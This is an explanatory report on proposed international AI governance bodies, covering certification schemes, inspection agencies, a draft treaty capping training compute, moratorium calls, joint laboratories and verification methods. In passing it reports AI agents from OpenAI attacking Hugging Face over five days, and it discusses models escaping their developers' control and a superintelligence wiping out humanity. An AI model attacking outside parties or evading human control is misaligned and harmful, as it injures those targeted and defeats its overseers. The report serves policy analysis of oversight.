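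6. Certified states can also refuse to sell AI chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.

Trager and colleagues leave room for different national laws but sketch one possible standard with three licences. The first covers each model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Before training begins, the developer tells the regulator about the data, training method and hardware, and either the developer or a third party evaluates the risks. The second licence is for the company, which must show that it has good security and has followed the rules in the past.

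Data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips, would need the third licence, and their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. A company that tried to avoid the first two licences would therefore struggle to find anywhere to train its models. The licences would apply to development as well as deployment, but few of the texts that governments have signed cover both.

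A country that can't afford a specialised regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, though it would still have to impose any penalties itself. Outside monitoring could also make the country's oversight more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspectors to a lift company's, since people might trust a safety sign less if it came from the building's owner.

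In the tougher version of the scheme, a country must ban imports from uncertified countries to be certified itself. Trager, Kreps and Harack include this requirement in their summary of the plan in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. Sanctions are often weak because each government would prefer others to bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, a government that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so enforcement becomes the default. But the tougher version is harder to launch, and it could collapse if one very large market left, because other members might drop the ban rather than lose that market too.

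### A country that loses its certificate

In a hypothetical mid-sized country, companies earn €2 billion a year from selling AI abroad, three quarters of it in certified states. The country has a sound licensing law and a regulator that costs €20 million a year. A new government decides that the regulator is slowing down the industry and dismisses most of its staff, but leaves the law in place.

A year later the IAIO's auditors find that one developer trained a model with three times the permitted number of operations without applying for a licence. The regulator missed this because it had no staff left to detect it. The IAIO offers to train new staff or to monitor the companies itself. The government refuses both, and the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

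The country's companies then lose their sales in certified states, worth €1.5 billion a year. A medical software firm in a neighbouring country, which built its product on one of their models, has to switch to another model or give up its own exports. Chip suppliers in certified states can no longer ship to the country, so a planned data centre stands half empty, though the chips already there keep working.

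The ban applies to every AI company in the country, including those that obeyed the law. This is unfair, but it gives them a strong reason to demand that the government rebuild the regulator, and the government can easily justify spending €20 million to recover €1.5 billion. But the amount at stake depends on how many states have joined. If certified states bought only 1% of the country's AI exports, losing the certificate would cost €20 million a year, and the government might see no reason to recover it.

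The government could instead complain to the World Trade Organization. Trager and colleagues argue that trade law allows restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they are not arbitrary or disguised protection for domestic firms. An agreed international standard and a published audit would help the importing states defend themselves.

If the unlicensed developer has published its model's weights, the penalty will not stop people in certified countries from using them, because customs officers cannot block downloads. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect that governments would need to develop their export controls further.

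Governments would also disagree about who should control such a body. Trager and colleagues consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those countries to join, but it would also let them judge their own regulators. Other options include a private non-profit organisation, such as ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership of governments and companies. Neither would need a treaty, but both would find it harder to gain governments' trust.

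### The aviation model

The idea of an international body that sets AI standards and certifies compliance comes mainly from civil aviation. ICAO, a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for flying. It audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and air traffic services, and publishes each state's level of compliance. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related rules, so a government whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to take the standards seriously.

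ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses, until the country had resolved a significant safety concern. An AI body would also need to provide such help, since a country may lack a competent regulator because it has no trained people rather than because it wants to undercut its neighbours.

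Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must account for much of this improvement, so the figures do not show how much the audits contributed, but they do show that an industry can grow enormously under common standards.

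Certification is harder for AI than for aviation. A foreign aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but a foreign model can reach users through any internet connection. Aviation regulators also know what they are trying to prevent, and they can usually recover the wreckage after a crash. Regulators have much less experience with models that escape their developers' control.

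The interests of the great powers also diverge more over AI than over aviation. No government gains when a rival's airliner crashes, but some might use an AI monitoring body to find out how advanced a rival's companies are, as Trager and colleagues concede. Even setting a threshold may require knowledge of the latest algorithms, which a frontier state might not want to share. They suggest that such a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reasons for it, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. Other members would then have to take the recommendation on trust, and China, for instance, might suspect that an American proposal was designed to hold back Chinese companies.

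### Are there regulators to certify?

The certification plan assumes that the leading AI countries have begun to regulate developers, which would give the IAIO something to audit. Three years later, this is only partly true. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared the rules in jurisdictions such as the EU, South Korea and Singapore. Almost all address the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international reference points, but they differ in nearly everything else, including legal form.

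Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define which models their rules cover. Fifteen of them use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself, so auditors in most of these jurisdictions would have no threshold to check models against. A quarter of the legal instruments also cover only one sector, such as finance or the courts, so those jurisdictions may have no regulator responsible for a general-purpose model during training.

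Agreement on subject matter should make a first set of common standards easier to write. Differences in form matter less if the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) judges outcomes, for example by checking whether someone outside the company examined its last three frontier models before release. The United States would be a difficult case either way, because its federal testing arrangements are voluntary and its binding rules come from states such as California.

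Trager and colleagues wanted governments to use a global summit to agree on milestones, and to settle the structure of the IAIO within six months. They noted that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. None of the four AI summits took up the idea.

### What the UN heard in September 2026

After incidents with AI agents over the summer, several people put proposals to the UN within two days. On 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that countries should work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Such a framework would presumably set out how governments and developers should identify, measure and reduce risks. It would both set norms and coordinate rules.

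The framework's importance would depend on who oversees it. "Independent oversight" could mean experts who comment on governments' reports once a year, or an audit body like the IAIO. The UN's scientific panel could supply evidence for the framework, but its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, so another body would have to do the overseeing. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will decide whether to pursue the idea.

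The next day Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Their requests, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), overlapped most on incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new weaknesses.

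Amodei proposed a narrower notification system, for incidents "significant to global security". The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. Bengio's choice to start with the definition makes sense, because companies and governments that agree on the need for reports may still disagree about nearly every case.

Delangue went furthest, suggesting mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, Hugging Face, in July. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days when it reconstructed the attack. With full traces, outsiders could check a developer's account of an incident instead of relying on its summary. Traces may contain commercial secrets and personal data, and they could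 show criminals how an attack worked, so someone would have to decide who may read them.

The two heads of frontier developers also both called for common standards. Altman wanted them for measuring what models can do and assessing the risks, and Amodei wanted global ones for testing models for misuse and loss of control. American and Chinese experts already cooperate most easily on measurement and testing. Amodei also wanted systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, which is a much bigger request than shared tests.

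Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members from developing these weapons by any means, so a ban on one method would add little to existing law. It could still be useful, but only if it made governments agree on how to test whether a model gives dangerous help with biology.

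Of the four, only Bengio called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's summary of the speech. Under a licence, a developer needs permission before it goes ahead, and someone else judges whether its evidence is good enough. Altman came close when he said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. But he placed this duty on the companies, and did not ask the Council for an authority that could tell OpenAI its evidence was too weak.

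The speakers also disagreed about why outside rules are necessary. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race. Stanciuc reports that Bengio rejected this excuse and said the companies could slow down if they chose to. Delangue worried more about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful systems, and warned against letting frightening stories drive decisions. He favoured more open-source tools, which would help defenders but would be hard to reconcile with a strict licensing scheme.

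### Would any of this change what developers do?

Critics of these bodies object that evidence and standards change little without the power to enforce them. Research on treaties partly supports this objection, since Hoffman's team found a benefit from enforcement but none from transparency or oversight alone. Critics can also point to the IPCC, since global greenhouse gas emissions have risen even though it has reported to governments since 1990.

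Ho and colleagues argue that some AI risks may require joint action before any harm occurs, and that governments are unlikely to act together while experts disagree about the dangers. They see a scientific panel as a promising first step towards action. That is a good reason to have a panel, but the IPCC's history suggests that governments can accept the science and still put off costly measures.

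Proponents argue that an international standards body can rely on states to enforce its standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, needs no police because national authorities decide who may land. Ho and colleagues say that many countries outside the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) follow its anti-money-laundering standards because they think doing so is in their interest. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. These figures cover governments' rules, not how much money criminals launder.

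Trager and colleagues also cite Hoffman's review as evidence that agreements enforced through trade and finance are the most likely to succeed. The review does not quite show this, because it did not test whether a trade ban makes countries follow a safety standard. The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members is a closer and fairly encouraging precedent.

A certification body that relies on other governments to enforce its decisions has the most power over countries that need foreign markets and chips. The Financial Action Task Force, for instance, has never put the United States or the United Kingdom on its lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. If the United States lost an AI certificate, other governments would have to ban the American models that their own hospitals, banks and ministries use, and they could hardly threaten to withhold chips that American companies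 design.

Certification would therefore be most useful for stopping developers from moving to or starting up in countries with weak rules. This could become important as training gets cheaper and more countries can host a frontier developer. But most frontier developers are currently in the country that the other members would find hardest to shut out.

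## Which bodies have been proposed to inspect developers, cap development or run it jointly?

Some proposals would give an international body much more power than one that certifies national regulators would have. A proposed agency like the IAEA would send inspectors to data centres and developers. A draft treaty from 2025 would ban everyone from training models above a certain size. It is the most detailed of the proposals, with 15 articles and numerical limits. Other plans would have governments build frontier AI together, and the strictest of these would ban anyone else from building it. All but the mildest proposals depend on controlling AI chips, because finished models are easy to copy.

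### An inspection agency

Both company leaders and their critics have asked for an inspection agency. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Sam Altman said the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, as Just Security reported. By July he was proposing a "simple framework" that involved a US-led forum. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, conceded that this framework was better than nothing but called for an international AI agency. They do not want a few companies or powerful states to decide the technology's future. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, point out that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate.

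International lawyers have also taken up the idea. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the companies' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

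The claim about rational restraint is consistent with the usual picture of an arms race, in which each side gains by cheating, if racing also endangers the racer. In the earlier example of two rival states, each got 3 if both complied and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, it got 5 and its rival got 0. Suppose cheating now means racing ahead on AI, and a race by either state has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster in which each state loses 30. The expected loss is then 3 for each state.

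| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −3, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets −3 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

A now does better by holding back if B does, but still does better by racing if B races. Restraint is therefore rational only for a state that trusts its rival to hold back too, and inspectors could provide grounds for that trust. Both governments also have to believe the danger is serious. If they put the chance of disaster at 5%, the expected loss falls to 1.5, and racing alone yields 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint.

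Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a system that such inspectors could belong to. National regulators would assess risks and approve training runs in advance, collect reports on how data centres are used, and control the release of models. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would fill the role of the NPT, barring states from importing advanced chips unless the agency has certified their regimes. The system resembles the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, but its penalty applies to chips rather than AI products.

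An agency that copied the IAEA more closely would have a founding statute, a board of governments and its own inspectors. Each state would sign a separate agreement to admit the inspectors, then declare its large data centres and every training run above an agreed size, whichever company owned them. Inspectors would compare the declarations with the data centres' records and ask for wider access if nobody could explain how a company had used its chips. If the state refused, the board could report it to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

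### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The most obvious difference is that model weights, unlike uranium, are not scarce. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who learned that someone had stolen a copy could not know how many more copies the thief had made. Keep the Future Human, an essay on limiting AI, contrasts hardware with software, which costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. Inspectors would therefore have to concentrate on chips and on the period before a model exists.

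Inspectors could track AI chips fairly well in place of uranium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power can be measured and that only a few companies have enough of it for frontier AI. The supply chain is also narrow, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. But chips keep no trace of their past calculations, so inspectors can't test them the way they test a uranium sample to see how far it has been enriched.

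The accounts would also have to be very accurate. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can explain 96% of the chips' time in a month. Repairs and idle periods might account for the other 4%. But if the chips were secretly training a model in that time, at half their top speed, they could carry out about 5 × 10²³ operations, fifty times the amount at which monitoring of a training run would begin under the 2025 draft treaty.

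The nuclear thresholds are also stable because they depend on physics. The IAEA has long used eight kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, whereas an AI agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds as training methods improved.

Private companies build frontier AI, but governments could still be responsible for it under an international agreement. IAEA agreements require a state to account for all nuclear material on its territory, regardless of who runs the plants, and a government could require OpenAI or Alibaba to keep similar records. Private ownership does raise the financial stakes. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of the draft treaty acknowledged that the AI market is much larger than the nuclear one and that the expected benefits of AI could be very high.

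He also said that AI should be easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, while a superintelligent AI that escaped control would kill its owner too. This gives a state a selfish reason to stop, but only if its leaders expect to lose control. Leaders who think the company's engineers can manage the system will treat it like any other weapon.

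The comparison is weakest on whom to inspect. An AI agency that exempted the leading powers, as the NPT does, would miss nearly all frontier developers. Better precedents are the treaties under which Washington and Moscow opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors.

### Could inspectors be spies?

Rivals would be right to worry that inspections could be used for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. An inspector at a frontier developer might see training methods worth billions to a competitor, and a state could request inspections mainly to learn how far ahead its rival was.

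Supporters of inspection reply that inspectors can do a lot without seeing these secrets. They can count chips and check how a company uses them without copying the code, and they can review sensitive files on the company's premises. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative new technology. This argument is strongest for limits on computation. It is less convincing for rules about what a model can do, because enforcing them requires testing the model, and a rival would learn a great deal from the results alone.

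### A treaty to halt development

An inspection agency could monitor AI development without stopping it, as the IAEA monitors nuclear power stations, but some researchers want a treaty that stops it. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Two years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a much more detailed draft treaty.

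In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose preventing anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that developers cannot reliably give a model particular goals, and that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

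The main limits concern the number of operations used in training:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are very low. The EU's AI Act allows training above 10²⁵ operations but attaches extra duties to it, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models above that level. DeepSeek-R1, a relatively cheap model, took about four times as many operations as the draft treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train successors at close to the same scale.

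Before a monitored run, the developer would report its code, data and planned number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Officials would then monitor it, perhaps asking for data at agreed points, and could pause it if they found something alarming. They could also authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for medicine.

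### Registering the chips

A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft treaty requires the owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to move it into a monitored facility. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and was roughly the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onwards and approve their sale or transfer. To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, mandatory reports, data on power consumption and intelligence.

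The limit is set this low so that a secret project with a small cluster would take a long time to break the ban. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in ordinary training, and developers typically get perhaps half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴.

But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods have been getting about three times more efficient each year. After three more years at that rate, a developer could build an equally capable model with 27 times fewer operations, so the same 16 chips would finish in under two months. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers.

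Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on much more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training over many scattered computers. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them or hear from their colleagues. The ban would still be hard to enforce, because officials can't detect an idea for a better algorithm by its size or electricity use.

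### Who would run the treaty?

An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. It would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, monitor training, test new models and update the thresholds. In an emergency, the head could act alone to change the main thresholds for up to 30 days. Other states could join the agreement, and the Council could expand to include some of them.

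Employees who suspected a violation could report it through secure, confidential channels, and the technical body would have to hide the identity of anonymous sources. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, and a member accused of a breach would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Council confirmed the breach, it could require more monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions.

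According to MIRI, the Council approves short-notice inspections, and its unanimity rule seems to let either power block one on its own territory. The IAEA's Board is better protected against this because no member has a veto. In practice, the two powers would rely mostly on their intelligence services and on the threat that if one resumed training, the other would too. A member that wanted to leave openly would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

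MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests a sequence, without dates, in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. In the second step, they set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They limit training only after testing ways to verify the limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second step.

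### States that stay outside

If the leading countries halted AI development, others could have time to catch up. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

They do not think the NPT's record is good enough. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined and then left. The world has survived these exceptions, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. Countries outside the draft treaty would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one still tried to build superintelligence, members could freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the Security Council.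 As a last resort, they could attack the facilities with a cyberattack or a narrow military strike.

Under the draft treaty, members that use force must normally exhaust the alternatives first, explain their reasons publicly, minimise harm to others and stop once the dangerous work stops. The Council would review whether any attack was necessary and proportionate. MIRI argues that states which understood the danger might attack even without a treaty, so agreed rules and alternatives to force would make war less likely.

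The legal basis for such a strike would be weak. A treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted them, and the UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Two countries cannot change this by signing an agreement with each other. In the Charter precedent that MIRI cites for lawful military action, the Security Council makes the decision. An attack based on faulty intelligence could also start the kind of war that the treaty is meant to prevent.

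### The cost of stopping

The most common objection to a halt is that it gives up the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, and that industry and financial markets would suffer, but reply that people would keep today's models and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Whether a halt is worthwhile depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can justify giving up much more than someone who puts it at one in a million, who would see mainly delayed cures and lost income.

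Others fear that governments would abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think racing ahead is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off or impossible, the surveillance would have brought very little benefit.

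The draft treaty controls training and largely leaves the use of existing models alone. Scher and colleagues warn that this works only if the halt comes before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. Negotiators who started now would first have to find out whether the leading companies had already trained such a model.

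### Calls for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They include press freedom and digital rights groups, and their reasons range from fraud, surveillance and lost jobs to the possible end of humanity.

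The text, which appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), asks governments to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier models at once and to start negotiating a binding agreement. Companies should also stop deploying the models, and investors should pause their funding. The moratorium would last until five conditions are met:

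1. Independent experts assess and certify advanced models before release, with access to the systems and proof that they can be shut down.
2. Companies disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies have a continuing duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it.
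5. Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The call goes further than the draft treaty in one respect, because it would stop the deployment and sale of frontier models as well as the training of new ones, but it is much less precise about everything else. The groups define frontier AI by its potential to cause "severe or widespread harm", without a number that an inspector could check, so two governments that both agreed to the call could still disagree about which models to switch off. The groups want regulators to have access to models but do not name an international body to coordinate those regulators or to decide when the five conditions have been met. It would be unfair to expect the detail of a treaty from the call, which is a demand that governments write one.

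The Future of Life Institute would start with national governments. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar non-compliant companies from the country's market. He also wants to halt AI that improves itself. Countries with large markets could begin without waiting for a treaty, though no country could check what happened in another's laboratories.

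*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty under which states would pause development once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* includes loss of control among those risks. Such a treaty is a compromise between halting development now and not halting it at all. The 2025 paper also reviews the treaty proposals and finds that most set lower computing thresholds than existing laws do.

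Governments might find this easier to sign, because they could keep the benefits of AI until testers found a specific danger. Scher and colleagues doubt that testers would find it in time. They think nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a pause that waits for proof could come too late. The institutes would also need access to models inside companies, which most institutes do not have.

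### A "CERN for AI"

Governments could also build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory founded by 12 states in 1954. Its member states share the costs according to their national income, each has one vote on its council, and the laboratory publishes its results. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to pool money, chips and researchers for the benefit of all members. The version that Ho and colleagues call the AI Safety Project would work on making AI safe rather than on building the most powerful models.

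Companies could carry on as before under this milder plan. The laboratory would give governments experts who understand frontier models and don't depend on a company for their salary. Smaller countries would get access to research they couldn't afford alone. But the laboratory would not oversee developers, so they could ignore any better testing methods it published.

An international laboratory would also struggle to keep up with frontier developers. Ho and colleagues worry that companies would not share their models with it, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed. Particle physicists have little commercial reason to leave CERN, but frontier developers can offer AI researchers far more money and computing power than a public laboratory usually can.

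Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than development by big technology companies or a single state. The members already share military secrets and could probably agree on security. But China would not be a member and might speed up its own work in response.

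### A laboratory with a monopoly

In the exclusive version, only the joint project may build the most advanced systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development, so the consortium would have no competitors to race against. They would share the benefits of its work and leave companies free to build narrower systems.

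*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* builds on that plan to address the risk that a state may cripple a rival's AI projects before the rival becomes dominant. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and coordinate safe development there. At first, it would use a streamlined decision process like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in the 1950s. The community's central authority could give binding orders to coal and steel companies and fine those that disobeyed.

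In 1946 the United States proposed such a monopoly for nuclear technology, in which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous activities and leave only the safe ones to individual countries. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working, and partly because it would lose its veto over punishments for violations. An international monopoly on frontier AI would raise similar questions, because either American companies would have to give up their lead or China would have to trust a project that began with American models and chips.

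An exclusive laboratory would also need nearly everything in the draft treaty, because members would have to find every large cluster of chips and stop anyone from using it for a rival project. One plan could follow the other. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their halt once certain conditions are met, including the existence of a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. They do not think joint control alone is enough, because nobody yet knows how to align superintelligent AI, and sharing control would not solve that technical problem.

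The most serious objection to a monopoly is that it concentrates power. Whoever controlled the laboratory would control the most powerful technology in the world, and there would be no competitor to turn to if they misused it. The host government might seize the laboratory, or a member's spies might copy the model weights and use them at home. Supporters can reply that a few company executives may otherwise hold the same power with less supervision. Members could also divide the computing power between several countries and require many governments to approve each use of a model. These precautions are sensible, but requiring more governments to agree would make it harder to act quickly in an emergency.

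A joint laboratory is also a developer, so it needs an overseer. Its member governments would be poor judges because they would have paid for the project and would hope to benefit from it. The founders would have to set up a separate inspectorate that has the right to stop a training run and whose staff do not answer to the laboratory's director.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared non-proliferation, verification and an international monopoly, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was the most feasible. They also found policies with a high return in all three cases. Better records of where chips are might be one, since an inspector, a treaty body and a monopoly laboratory would all need them.

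### The designs side by side

| | Inspection agency | Draft treaty on superintelligence | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Body** | International agency with a board and inspectors | Executive Council, initially the US and China, and a technical body | Laboratory run by member governments |
| **Defined task** | Monitor national rules, data centres and large training runs | Prevent superintelligence by limiting training, chips and research | Milder form: shared research. Exclusive form: all frontier development |
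| **Dated plan** | No agreed timetable | Stages without dates; a review every three years once in force | No agreed timetable |
| **Duty to report** | States declare large data centres and training runs | Reports on training above 10²² operations and on large chip clusters | Milder form: none for companies. Exclusive form: members would have to declare chips |
| **Outside check** | Inspectors, within limits that states accept | Inspectors, whistleblowers and national intelligence | Milder form: none for companies. Exclusive form: needs inspectors for outsiders and for itself |
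| **Consequence of a breach** | Loss of chip imports, or a report to the Security Council | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Milder form: none for companies. Exclusive form: members would have to shut down rival projects |
| **Main objection** | Rivals could use inspections to spy | The world loses the benefits of better AI, and outsiders may carry on | Too much power in one place |
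| **Reply** | Inspectors can check chips without copying code | Existing and narrow AI stay available; members cut off outsiders' chips | A few executives may otherwise hold the same power |

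## How could an international body check what developers do?

Any of the proposed agencies would need to know who is using large numbers of AI chips, and for what. If states and developers cooperated, inspectors could already count chips, interview staff and test models. But they could not yet prove, without seeing a developer's secrets, that a data centre did only the work its owner declared. It is also unclear what inspectors should measure. The computation used in training is the easiest to count, but developers get more out of each operation every year, and the leading companies disagree about what measure should replace it.

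### Four claims to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, started from the IAEA's way of dividing up the job and adapted it to AI. In their version, an inspector who can confirm four claims can be confident that a state is complying:

1. The developer produced its declared models, and their outputs, in the way it says it did.
2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing result on a safety test.
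3. The known data centres did no large-scale work beyond what their owners declared.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

Claims 3 and 4 are about whether declarations are complete, which is also the harder problem for the IAEA. A state that wanted to cheat would do so on the claim with the weakest check, so even perfect tests of declared models provide little assurance if inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared site.

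Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. They considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Checks on smaller projects would have to be more precise and would extend to small computer clusters and even people's homes.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford study, examines several possible agreements one by one, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It concludes that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative technology. Baker and colleagues are a little more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the technical checks until engineers have made substantial progress. The two studies are compatible because some agreements need much less precise checks than others.

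### What inspectors can observe

The table shows the main methods and how close they are to use.

| What inspectors observe | Methods | Who must cooperate | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Sales records, counts on site, security features inside the chip | Chip makers, data centre owners and their governments | Counting is possible now; secure chips need new designs and outside vetting |
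| **Data centres and power** | Satellite images, intelligence, power sensors | Nobody for images and intelligence; the owner and its government for sensors | Images and intelligence are available; tamper-proof sensors still need work |
| **Training runs** | Rerunning samples, monitoring traffic between chips | The developer, and both sides to secure the equipment | Unsolved technical problems |
| **Model behaviour** | Tests by outsiders | The developer | In use by consent; the tests themselves have gaps |
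| **Staff** | Whistleblower channels, interviews | Employees, and a government that lets them speak | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |

Inspectors can compare a chipmaker's sales records with the chips they find in declared data centres to check where the chips are. To learn what the chips are used for, inspectors could confidentially analyse logs that the chips keep of their computations. Many chips already have related features to protect against hackers, such as secure boot, which lets a machine start only with approved software.

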